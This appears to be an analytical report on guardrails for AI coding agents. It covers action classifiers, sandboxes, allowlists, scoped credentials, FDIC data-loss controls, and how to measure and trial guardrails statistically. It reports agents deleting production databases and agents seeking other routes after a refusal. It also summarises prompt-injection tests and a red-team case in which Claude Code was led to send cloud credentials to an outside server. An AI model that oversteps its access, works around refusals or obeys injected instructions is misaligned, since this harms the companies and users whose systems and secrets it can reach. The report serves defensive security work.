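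Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A developer can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals, because users approve dangerous requests too. After a refusal, Codex found an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. The rest presumably ended with a question to the user or an unfinished task, so a wrong block can be more disruptive than a retry.

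The reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It did less well in the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In that test, 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without the reviewer and 5.8% succeeded with it, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

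No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it. That left Anthropic's classifier very few attacks to stop, so the test provides very little evidence about how good the classifier is.

### Judging a command by what it does

Both companies' checks have to work out what a command will do before it runs, which can be impossible from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions a project has stored under the name "clean". It deletes temporary files in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

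The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command in that environment with the network turned off, and records what happens. It writes a short report listing the files that changed, any attempts to connect to the network, and any passwords or keys that the command read. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

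The researchers used two test sets. SABER has 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. The other set, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
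|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In the hidden-harm tests, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the same command in 3.9% of the matching safe tasks. It couldn't tell the two kinds of task apart, which is unsurprising because they differed only in the tool's code.

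The check's accuracy seems to depend on running the command. When a model instead read the project's files and predicted the command's effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the check blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the check blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. A model that is unsure what a command will do can avoid harm by blocking many commands, but developers wouldn't put up with that for long.

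The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode. The researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so it could do better with Anthropic's own models. They also designed the second set of tests around the weakness that Caper fixes. SABER is the fairer test, and Caper cut harm on it by about a third when both systems ran inside Claude Code.

Caper may also interrupt ordinary work more than the 1.0% suggests, because that figure counts only blocks of the one command that completes each safe task. On SABER, Caper blocked 24% of all commands, though many of those blocks were presumably correct, since the tasks contain traps. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% when no approval was needed. Caper wasn't tested on developers' everyday work, so it has no equivalent of auto mode's 0.4%.

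Speed is less of a problem. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as when the model had no report to read, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed. For an agent that runs 2,000 commands a day, these delays total about two hours.

A larger limitation is that Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox. If a command would delete a database on another company's servers, Caper can detect the attempted connection but can't safely let the command run to find out what it does. The PocketOS agent's deletion might have looked like any other network request. Caper could still have blocked the agent for reading an access key that the task didn't require, but that decision would again depend on a model's judgment of what the user had authorised.

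## Do access limits work better than inspection?

A DLP rule or an action classifier has to recognise each harmful event as it happens, while an access limit makes a whole class of events impossible, harmful or not. An agent with no network connection can't upload a customer list, however well an attacker has disguised the data, but it also can't download a library it needs for its task.

Within the class it covers, a working access limit therefore has a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. This can still be worthwhile. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's uploads to unfamiliar websites is a leak, and each leak loses 1,000 hours of work. Blocking all these uploads saves time overall if blocking a harmless one wastes less than about six minutes, which is plausible if the agent can use an approved site instead.

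Access limits also work better against an agent that keeps trying. Each attempt is another chance for a classifier to miss, but a limit with no gaps stops every attempt. If the limit does have a gap, though, an agent that finds it can get through every time.

Access limits probably work better than inspection for the harms they cover, as long as somebody tests them. The evidence comes mostly from individual incidents, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses with and without access limits.

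### The FDIC's ban on copying to USB drives

The FDIC had far more DLP alerts about removable media than its one reviewer could read. From 18 March 2016, it barred staff and contractors from copying data to removable media unless a division or office director approved an exception. As of 28 June, 1,089 of its 16,922 network accounts (6%) still had permission to do so, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General. American Banker's *FDIC's Gruenberg admits mistakes in cybersecurity hearing* reports that the exceptions covered staff of the inspector general's own office and of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

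The ban addressed a real problem. Nextgov's *FDIC leads agencies in major cyber incidents* (2017) reports that the FDIC had 10 of the federal government's 16 major security incidents in fiscal 2016, and links them to removable media. But the audit doesn't show how much the ban reduced losses. Before the ban began, the FDIC had already discovered all seven of the major incidents it reported to Congress that spring. There is also no earlier count to compare them with, because the government only defined "major incident" in October 2015. Alerts about USB copying fell, but they would have fallen even if employees had switched to copying data another way.

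The 6% may also understate the remaining risk, since the people who kept permission were presumably those who copied files most. If they had done half of all the copying, the ban would have stopped only half of it. The inspector general called the exceptions a continued risk. The FDIC planned to encrypt whatever these people copied, which helps if someone loses a drive but not if an employee takes one on purpose.

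An earlier block had already failed. In 2013 the FDIC used software to stop employees with access to "living wills" (large banks' confidential plans for their own failure) from copying files to removable media. *The FDIC's Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (FDIC Office of Inspector General, 2016) describes an employee whom the agency added to the blocked group in November 2013. In September 2015, just before leaving, the employee copied parts of three living wills to an unencrypted USB drive. Technical staff found a flaw in the software that could allow copying in certain circumstances, and concluded that it may have been the cause. The FDIC had no procedure for testing the block.

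Inspection by DLP software detected the copying that the access limit had failed to prevent. Investigators also recovered a paper summary of a fourth living will from the employee, who had emailed sensitive information to two personal accounts some months earlier. A perfect USB block would not have prevented the employee from taking the paper summary or sending the emails.

Gruenberg (2016), then the FDIC's chairman, told Congress in *Information Security at the FDIC* that most tests of the block between October 2015 and April 2016 had succeeded, but some had found defects. The FDIC planned to install a new version of the software and test it regularly.

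### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox applies the same idea to an agent's commands. According to *Sandboxing*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder by default and connect only to approved sites. The operating system enforces the file limits, including on any program that a command starts. These limits would stop an agent from deleting a developer's other projects or sending a password to an unapproved server.

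But commands can still read most of the computer by default, so the file limits do little to prevent leaks unless the network limits work too. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools rely on permission rules. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default, but not its editing tool or agents from other companies that run inside the editor. A sandboxed agent can also write harmful code that takes effect when the developer runs it outside the sandbox.

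Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut approval prompts by 84%. If one in 1,000 prompts preceded a harmful action before the sandbox, and every harmful action still needs approval, about one in 160 would now. That should make prompts somewhat easier for developers to take seriously.

The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts and doesn't show whether the agent does less harm. Many of the missing prompts were for commands that now run without approval, and some of these could delete unsaved work in the project folder. Companies may still find the sandbox worthwhile, because developers who see fewer prompts have less reason to turn them all off.

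Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the documentation suggests running it outside. For many teams, Docker would be one of the first exceptions to the sandbox.

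Stronger isolation has other drawbacks. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files. Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept the virtual machine only for code that the agent runs. Access limits can also make inspection harder. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

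Buyers may also struggle to judge how good a sandbox is. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, complains that vendors rarely document a sandbox well enough for anyone to know how far to trust it.

### Lists of permitted destinations

Most agents need to reach some websites, so a network limit usually includes a list of allowed sites. Cursor lets customers restrict sandboxed commands to their own list, add Cursor's default sites to that list, or allow everything. Administrators can enforce lists of allowed and blocked sites across the company.

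One experiment shows why such a list is useful. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code what looked like routine setup instructions. The instructions included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the user had supplied the instructions, and that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

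This is probably too pessimistic about classifiers. Auto mode, which Anthropic described a month later, has an absolute rule against sending secrets outside the company. The 25 runs also repeated a single prompt, so 24 out of 25 isn't a general success rate for such tricks. But a list of allowed servers that left out the outside one would have stopped all 24 without anyone interpreting the instructions.

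An allowlist doesn't stop data from being sent to a site that is on it. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers because Cowork has to connect to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request to its servers carries the token issued for that session.

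Coding agents face a similar problem with code-hosting sites, where an attacker can have an account too. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out, but few developers could work without it, so content inspection is still needed there. Claude Code's built-in network filter checks the name of the destination but doesn't decrypt the traffic. A company that wants to inspect the contents has to run its own filter and keep it working with every tool its agents use.

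### A leaked key that works for an hour

A narrow, short-lived credential limits what an agent can do on another system and for how long. In Cowork, the user's main credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a token with fewer permissions that lasts for one session, and the company can revoke it separately. Cloudflare sells a sandbox that adds credentials to requests as they pass through the network, so the agent never holds the key and can't leak it. The agent can still misuse whatever access the key provides.

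Suppose an agent writes a storage key into a public log at 10:20, and the company takes five days to notice and revoke it. A permanent key would work for those five days, but a one-hour key issued at 10:00 would stop working at 11:00.

| When an attacker finds the key | Access with the permanent key | Access with the one-hour key |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10:21 the same day | 5 days | 39 minutes |
| 9:00 the next day | 4 days | None |
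| Ten days later | None | None |

Five days is fast, since most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian followed from 2022 still worked years later. If nobody revoked the permanent key, the attacker who arrived on the tenth day would get in too. The one-hour key expires even if nobody notices the leak.

The attacker who arrives at 10:21 is harder to stop. Attackers can find leaked keys that fast, and 39 minutes is long enough to copy a customer list or delete a database. Cutting access from five days to 39 minutes therefore doesn't reduce the damage proportionally.

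Narrow permissions limit the damage a fast attacker can do. If the key can only read one folder of test results, the attacker can see those results but can't delete anything. The key also mustn't allow its holder to create new keys, because those could keep working after the one-hour limit.

The company needs a service that issues these keys and renews them for tasks that run longer than an hour. If that service fails, the agents stop working. The service also needs long-lasting permissions of its own, which the agents must not be able to use. Somebody also has to work out which permissions each task needs, which is probably why so many keys grant more than their tasks require.

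Issuing narrow keys won't help much if an agent can still find broad ones. The PocketOS agent used a key it had found in the code, so a narrower key for its assigned task might not have prevented the deletion.

### Keeping agents out of production

A company can also give agents a separate copy of its systems, with no credentials for the real ones. Replit's agent and Claude Opus 5 could not have destroyed production databases from such an environment, however badly they misunderstood the task.

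Separation doesn't protect against mistakes that reach production later, such as a bug in agent-written code that the company releases. An agent can also leak real customer records if the test system contains copies of them.

The main difficulty is keeping the copy realistic. If the test database is six months out of date, the agent may write code that passes every test but fails on the production database. Some work has to happen in production, such as diagnosing an outage that occurs only there. Read-only access is a reasonable compromise for this work, and Anthropic says companies can give it to agents far more widely than write access. It prevents deletion but not leaks, so inspecting what the agent reads and sends is still useful.

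### Tools the agent never sees

Developers can also leave a tool off the list the model receives. Bui (2026), who built the open-source coding agent OpenDev, argues for this approach in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. OpenDev's first version switched the main agent into a restricted mode while it planned a change, but the agent sometimes failed to leave that mode and the user had to step in. In the current version, a separate planning agent receives tools for reading and searching but none for editing code, so it can't request an edit that the software would have to refuse.

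Withholding a tool has an advantage over refusing actions, since agents sometimes respond to a refusal by looking for another way. An agent that never had an editing tool gets no refusal to work around. However, Bui reports no measurements of this, so the case for it rests on the design and one team's experience.

Hiding a tool from an agent works only if the remaining tools can't do the same job. Hiding a file deletion tool achieves little if the agent can still run shell commands, because many of them can delete files. Zed similarly argues that rules forbidding particular commands can't cover every way of getting the same result. Hiding tools therefore suits a planner or a code reviewer better than an agent that has to build and test software. Somebody also has to choose the tools for each kind of task, and an agent with too few will fail at the task or keep asking for help.

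### Exceptions and untested limits

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found access limits in 16 of them, more than any other type of control. But no company seems to have published how many exceptions it grants to coding agents, how many tasks its limits break or how many incidents they prevent. Anthropic's 84%, the best-known figure, measures none of these.

Exceptions probably do accumulate. When a developer using Claude Code's sandbox approves a new site, the agent can usually reach it from then on. If a company grants five exceptions a week and never removes any, it has 260 after a year. If each one expires after 30 days, it has about 21 at any time, because

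$$\text{exceptions in force} = \text{exceptions granted per day} \times \text{days each one lasts}$$

Expiry dates are a cheap fix, though developers will have to renew the exceptions they still need.

Central control only partly solves this. An administrator can stop Claude Code's users from adding their own permitted sites. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code combines the company's list of folders where commands may write with the user's own list, so commands may be able to write to folders the company didn't list.

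Agents also become more useful as they get more access, so companies will be under pressure to loosen the limits. By May 2026, Anthropic was routinely giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It reasoned that as agents became more capable, not using them meant giving up more. Other companies will probably reason the same way, including some with weaker safeguards.

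The most worrying problem is a limit that people wrongly believe works. The FDIC's block was in place for almost two years before the employee with the living wills showed that it could fail. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands run without it after a warning. When *Agent Sandboxing* announced Cursor's sandbox, some models didn't support it and used a list of approved commands instead. A company could therefore have sandboxing in its policy and still have agents running outside a sandbox.

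Anthropic found that established components, such as the operating system's isolation features, held up well in its products, while the parts it had built itself failed, including the filter that let files through to an attacker's account. So companies should probably use mature sandboxing tools where they can and be especially suspicious of anything custom-built.

An access limit is at least much easier to test than a classifier. Measuring a classifier's miss rate precisely takes hundreds of dangerous actions, but one harmless attempt to reach a forbidden site shows whether that machine blocks that route. The FDIC's block failed only in certain circumstances, so a company would need to repeat the test on each type of machine and after each software update.

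## What metrics would show that guardrails reduce risk?

The best evidence that a guardrail reduces risk would be that developers who have it cause fewer harmful incidents than similar developers who don't. A company with 1,000 developers could collect this evidence in about a year for fairly common incidents. For rare, severe ones it would take many years, so the company also has to rely on seeded tests and near misses. A count of blocked actions, which most companies already have, is nearly useless for measuring risk.

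Suppose an action classifier has the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 and checks a million actions a month. One month, the number of blocks doubles. Here are three hypothetical explanations.

| | Actions checked | Dangerous attempts | Blocks | Dangerous actions that ran |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 100 | 4,100 | 17 |
| Developers use agents twice as much | 2,000,000 | 200 | 8,200 | 34 |
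| Somebody adds a rule that misfires | 1,000,000 | 100 | 8,200 | 17 |
| A new model attempts far more dangerous actions | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 8,100 | 850 |

Dividing blocks by actions would account for extra usage but wouldn't show whether a bad rule or a dangerous model caused the blocks. Retries also inflate the count, since an agent that attempts a refused action five times adds five blocks. The tax agency's rising DLP incident counts were ambiguous in the same way.

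Uber avoids this mistake with a guardrail for its customer-facing agents. According to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), the company uses block rates to decide what to investigate and calculates error rates only from examples that have known answers or that reviewers have checked.

### Nine measures

A company could learn most of what it needs from nine measures. Each has an obvious way to improve the number without reducing risk.

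| Measure | Formula | Data source | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agent actions the guardrail checked ÷ all agent actions | Guardrail logs, compared with network logs and AI vendors' bills | Leave unapproved agents out of the total |
| False negative rate on seeded tests | Seeded harmful actions that got through ÷ all seeded harmful actions | Tests that the security team writes | Reuse tests the guardrail has already passed |
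| Precision of blocks | Harmful actions in a random sample of blocks ÷ blocks in the sample | Human review | Call every broken rule "harmful" |
| Harm among allowed actions | Estimated harmful actions allowed ÷ all actions allowed | Human review of a random sample | Sample mostly trivial actions |
| Time lost per wrongful block | Minutes lost ÷ wrongful blocks | Timestamps and short questions to developers | Count only the agent's retry |
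| Override and exception rate | Blocks overridden ÷ all blocks, and exceptions in force per 100 developers | Guardrail logs and settings files | Turn frequent overrides into permanent allow rules |
| Movement to unapproved tools | Developers using an unapproved agent ÷ all developers, with and without the guardrail | Device scans and network logs | Stop looking |
| Severity-weighted incidents | 1,000 × total severity weight ÷ developer-months | Incident reports, outages, restored backups | Downgrade or don't report incidents |
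| Time to contain | Median time from the harmful action to the point where it can do no more damage | Incident records and drills | Start the clock at detection |

Coverage, the share of agent activity that passes through the guardrail, matters most because the error rates describe only that activity. The total amount of agent activity has to come from a source other than the guardrail's own logs, because using those logs would always give 100% coverage.

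Seeded tests need harmless counterparts, like the safe twins that Wu and colleagues built to test Caper. Otherwise a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score. The tests also need to differ from the examples used to adjust the guardrail. Uber checks changes to its guardrail on different examples from the ones that prompted them, and keeps near-duplicates in the same set.

A guardrail's overall score can depend on the mix of tests, because adding more easy ones would improve it. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a set of tests for enterprise agents, measures residual risk, which is the share of risky tasks that still end in a violation with the guardrail on. It reports this share separately for risks that are visible locally, risks that an action reveals, and risks that depend on the state of the system.

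Reporting precision and the false negative rate separately is also better than combining them into one score. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends this because a wrongful block wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a real violation through. The guardrail it tested had a precision of 73% and missed 31% of violations. The paper warns that these figures come from constructed cases and that nobody has measured the guardrail on representative traffic.

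The company should write down what counts as harmful before anyone reviews blocks. On Uber's benchmark, the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. It also blocked 92% of the messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. If blocking those mixed messages is correct, the false positive rate stays at 3.6%, but if they should have been allowed, the same decisions produce a rate of 17.1%.

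Harm among allowed actions is the hardest of the nine metrics to measure. In the "before" row above, 17 of about 996,000 allowed actions were dangerous, so a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including even one. Reviewers are more likely to find harmful actions if they concentrate on those that delete things, touch production or send data out. If 20,000 allowed actions are of this kind, and reviewers check a random 2,000 and find two that were harmful, the company can estimate that about 20 of the 20,000 were harmful. But it would still know very little about the other 976,000. Even if a random sample of 1,000 of those contained no harmful actions, as many as 2,900 of the 976,000 could be harmful.

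A second model can check many more actions than people can. At Uber, a stronger model judges unlabelled examples without access to the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample where they agree, since both models could make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues report, without giving sample sizes, that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows under 2% of the interactions it should block. The guardrail checks only users' messages and the agents' final replies, so these rates don't apply to the commands a coding agent runs.

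Timestamps underestimate the time lost to a wrongful block if the agent gives up and the developer has to finish the task. *LatentRiskBench* sensibly also counts rewriting or escalating a harmless action as a false positive, since an unnecessary approval prompt takes time. Vendors' productivity figures can't replace these measurements. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but developers who were already more productive may be more likely to use auto mode.

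Somebody has to read the reasons for exceptions as well as count the approvals. When TIGTA audited one kind of exception at the IRS, every user who had it had the required approval, but one had answered "Data" when asked how they would safeguard the data.

Anthropic rated the severity of actions from 0 to 10 when it compared flagged sessions. Zero is a fully reversible change to local files, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This second rating is worth copying because an agent that deletes a database on clear instructions hasn't misbehaved.

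Severity scores shouldn't be added up, because ten incidents at severity 1 would count as much as leaking all the company's source code. Weights based on cost make more sense, such as 1 for a minor incident, 10 for a moderate one and 100 for a severe one.

### Comparing teams with and without the guardrail

A company can start by running the guardrail in log-only mode for everyone for a month. It can then review a sample of what the guardrail would have blocked and estimate its precision before it interrupts anybody. But log-only mode can't show how agents and developers respond to a block. It also doesn't prevent harm, so the company should keep its most important access limits on throughout.

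The company can then turn on blocking for a randomly chosen half of its teams and leave the rest in log-only mode. Both groups produce the same kinds of records, and other changes, such as a new model release, affect both. A before-and-after comparison would mix up the guardrail's effect with the new model's.

If managers want every team to have the guardrail soon, the company can stagger the rollout, switching it on for a random quarter of the teams every two months. Each month, it can compare incident rates between teams that have the guardrail and teams still waiting. The order has to be random because if the most enthusiastic teams go first, their incident rate may differ for reasons unrelated to the guardrail.

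Inference hooks offer a log-only mode and a percentage rollout, but the percentage applies to requests, so a single developer's work would fall into both groups. It would be better to exempt randomly chosen teams through the role-based exemption setting, though the company would then need another source of records for those teams.

Even with random assignment, the guardrail can affect teams that don't have it. Suppose it only pushes risky jobs onto colleagues in the other group, and each group would have had 50 incidents without it. If ten incidents move across, the company records 40 with the guardrail and 60 without, which looks like a reduction of a third even though the total is still 100. Spillover can also hide a real benefit, because a guardrail that stops one team from putting a password in shared code protects every team that uses the code. Assigning whole departments that share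 code and systems, or attributing each incident to the team that started the task, would reduce both problems.

Reporting bias can be just as large. Suppose the guardrail cuts incidents from 20 to 10, but the company watches teams with the guardrail more closely, so it discovers 90% of their incidents and only 40% of the other teams'. It would record nine incidents with the guardrail and eight without. To avoid this, the company should look for incidents the same way in both groups, preferably using evidence that doesn't come from the guardrail, such as outages and restored backups. The people who grade severity shouldn't know which group an incident came from. Uneven flagging may have similarly biased Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode.

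### How many developers a trial needs

Let $\lambda_0$ be the number of incidents per developer-month without the guardrail and $\lambda_1$ the number with it. If each group contributes $n$ developer-months and incidents are independent, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for $n$ gives

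$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)^2}$$

Detecting a drop from 1 incident per 100 developer-months to 0.5 requires $n = 7.84 \times 0.015 / 0.005^2$, or about 4,700 developer-months in each group. The last column of the table below assumes a company with 500 developers in each group.

| Incidents per 1,000 developer-months, without → with | Developer-months per group | Length of trial |
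|---|---:|---:|
| 10 → 2 | 1,500 | 3 months |
| 10 → 5 | 4,700 | 9 months |
| 1 → 0.5 | 47,000 | 8 years |

Incidents cluster by team because some teams do riskier work than others. If teams have eight developers and their underlying incident rates are typically about 50% above or below the average, the trial would take about 11 months instead of nine.

Severity weights make a trial much slower. Suppose 90% of incidents have a weight of 1, 9% a weight of 10, and 1% a weight of 100. One severe incident can then outweigh all the others in a group, so detecting a halving of the weighted total takes about 14 times as many developer-months as it would without weights, or 66,000 per group. It makes more sense to test the guardrail's effect on the unweighted number of incidents and report the weighted total beside it.

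A company that has no incidents could still have an incident rate above zero. With a true rate of $\lambda$, the chance of no incidents over $n$ developer-months is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. So the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. For 1,000 developers over three months, that is 1 per 1,000 developer-months. If the company averaged one incident per 2,000 developer-months before it had a guardrail, it would have a 22% chance of a quarter with no incidents even without one.

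Near misses happen more often than incidents, so counting them can shorten a trial. If a company has ten near misses for every incident and the guardrail reduces both in proportion, the eight-year trial in the table would take about nine months. The company should define near misses as harmful actions that ran but did no lasting damage, such as a deletion that somebody reversed from a backup. If it also counted dangerous actions that the guardrail stopped, it would record more near misses the better the guardrail worked.

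Seeded tests are faster still. About 200 tests of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false negative rate from 20% to 10%, and a security team could probably run them in a week. But they cover only dangers somebody thought of, so they can't replace incident counts.

### A trial of phishing training

No company seems to have published a randomised trial of whether a coding-agent guardrail reduces harm, but there is a good one of phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link immediately got some form of training. In the control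 group, the link led to an ordinary error page.

On average, training lowered the share of people who clicked by only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. Which email people received affected the click rate far more.

| Simulated email | Share who clicked |
|---|---:|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

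If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email, trained them, and then sent the password email, it could have reported a 94% drop in clicks. Almost all of that drop would have happened because the second email was easier to recognise. A company that introduces a guardrail in the same month as a safer model could similarly credit the guardrail with a reduction in risk that came from the model.

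The trial also shows why it's misleading to compare people who chose to use something with people who didn't. Employees who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one but didn't finish. But each additional static session completed was associated with about 18% higher odds. Ho and colleagues think the content of the training may explain some of this, but they can't rule out that the people who finished were different to begin with. Only the comparison between randomly assigned groups is reliable, and it includes everyone the hospital assigned to training, even though more than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds.

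The researchers also calculated in advance that 2,693 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five points. They had more people than that, plus eight months of results for each person, which helped them detect a much smaller effect.

Even so, some of the data was wrong. In each of two months, a filter quarantined nearly all the test emails to one part of the control group. Microsoft's security software also followed some of the links, and those visits looked like employee clicks. The researchers removed the data affected by both problems. A company testing guardrails should look for similar faults, such as a team that appears safe because its agents stopped sending logs.

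The trial measured clicks on simulated emails, a kind of seeded test, so it doesn't show how many real breaches training prevents. Its control group also got no reminder that phishing exists. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) examined which parts of training work. According to Ho and colleagues, that study found that people who got training did no better than people who were only warned by email of consequences if they failed again. So a guardrail trial might benefit from a third group, whose developers know that the company logs their agents' actions but whose agents are never blocked. If that group improves as much as the one with blocking, the company could avoid wrongful blocks by relying on logging alone.

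### What insurers' data can show

Insurers have records from thousands of companies, so they can study incidents that are too rare for one company to measure. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared organisations' security measures with what happened to those organisations. Both authors list an affiliation with Coalition, a cyber insurer that also produced one of the 18 studies.

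The best-supported measures were reducing the number of ways into a company's systems and installing security updates quickly. In a study by Marsh, an insurance broker, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for example by closing connections they didn't need, were 5.6 times less likely to make a claim. The review has no result for DLP, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from missing results, because researchers mostly study what they can scan from outside a company.

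None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and some of their results are hard to explain as effects of the security measure. For example, companies that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% paid, compared with 81% of other companies). A second login step doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files, so these companies were probably better at security generally, including backups. The same may be true of companies that adopt guardrails for coding agents early.

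The effect of multi-factor authentication also depends on how it is implemented. In a Microsoft study, it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%, but in Marsh's data on whole organisations, it had the weakest association with fewer claims of the 11 measures tested. The review suggests that companies may have rolled it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients faced more capable attackers. An insurer would therefore learn more by asking applicants how much their guardrails cover than whether they have any.

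Insurers need very large samples too. At-Bay, another insurer, reported claims from 0.12% of the companies in one analysis. A study would need about 39,000 companies in each group to detect a halving of that rate.

In *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research says it has been "clawing together" any systematic studies it can find, to help local governments choose which security measures to adopt.

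### Proposed standards

There doesn't yet seem to be an accepted standard for measuring whether agent guardrails reduce harm. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for help with measurement in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) published a draft list of terms for attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make companies' figures easier to compare, but the draft doesn't provide a way to test a guardrail.

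NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the most useful official document so far. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says some practices may suit companies that use such agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The agencies also recommend drills, which are a good way to measure time to contain without waiting for a real incident.

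A company that adopts these definitions should keep a separate count of hijacked agents. The agencies treat an action that results from an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. A guardrail that prevented only prompt injection would therefore not lower the count of control incidents. The agencies also recommend scoring severity but leave the scores to future work, so for now each company has to choose its own.

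*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a separate score for each layer of protection, which would help a company find out which layer failed. One such score is the share of sensitive tasks in which the software waits for a person's approval, but a product could score 100% on it while developers approved everything. The paper also proposes a human intervention rate, the share of tasks that need any further action from a person, which is a reasonable measure of how much a guardrail interrupts work.

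### A scorecard for 1,000 developers

The table shows invented data for one quarter at a company with 1,000 developers. The guardrail blocks actions for a random half of the teams and only logs them for the rest. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | What the company checked | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Logs against network records and bills | 88% | Find the missing 12% |
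| False negative rate | 200 new seeded tests, 200 safe twins | 12% missed (8–17%), 1% of twins blocked | Study the 24 misses |
| Precision of blocks | 400 random blocks | 3% harmful (2–5%) | Accept if wrongful blocks are cheap |
| Harm among allowed actions | 2,000 of 20,000 high-risk actions | 2 found, so about 20 (2–72) | Add similar cases to the tests |
| Time lost per wrongful block | 50 wrongful blocks | Median 1 minute, average 4 | Fix the few slow cases |
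| Overrides and exceptions | All logs, plus a sample of reasons | 9% overridden, 14 exceptions per 100 developers | Give every exception an expiry date |
| Unapproved agents | Device scans | 6% of developers with blocking, 4% without | Watch; this could be chance |
| Incidents per 1,000 developer-months | Reports, outages and backups | 2.0 with blocking (3 incidents), 4.7 without (7) | Continue the trial |
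| The same, weighted by severity | The same ten incidents | 8.0 with blocking, 4.7 without | Investigate the one moderate incident |
| Time to contain | Ten incidents and four drills | Median 40 minutes, longest 3 days | Find out what took three days |

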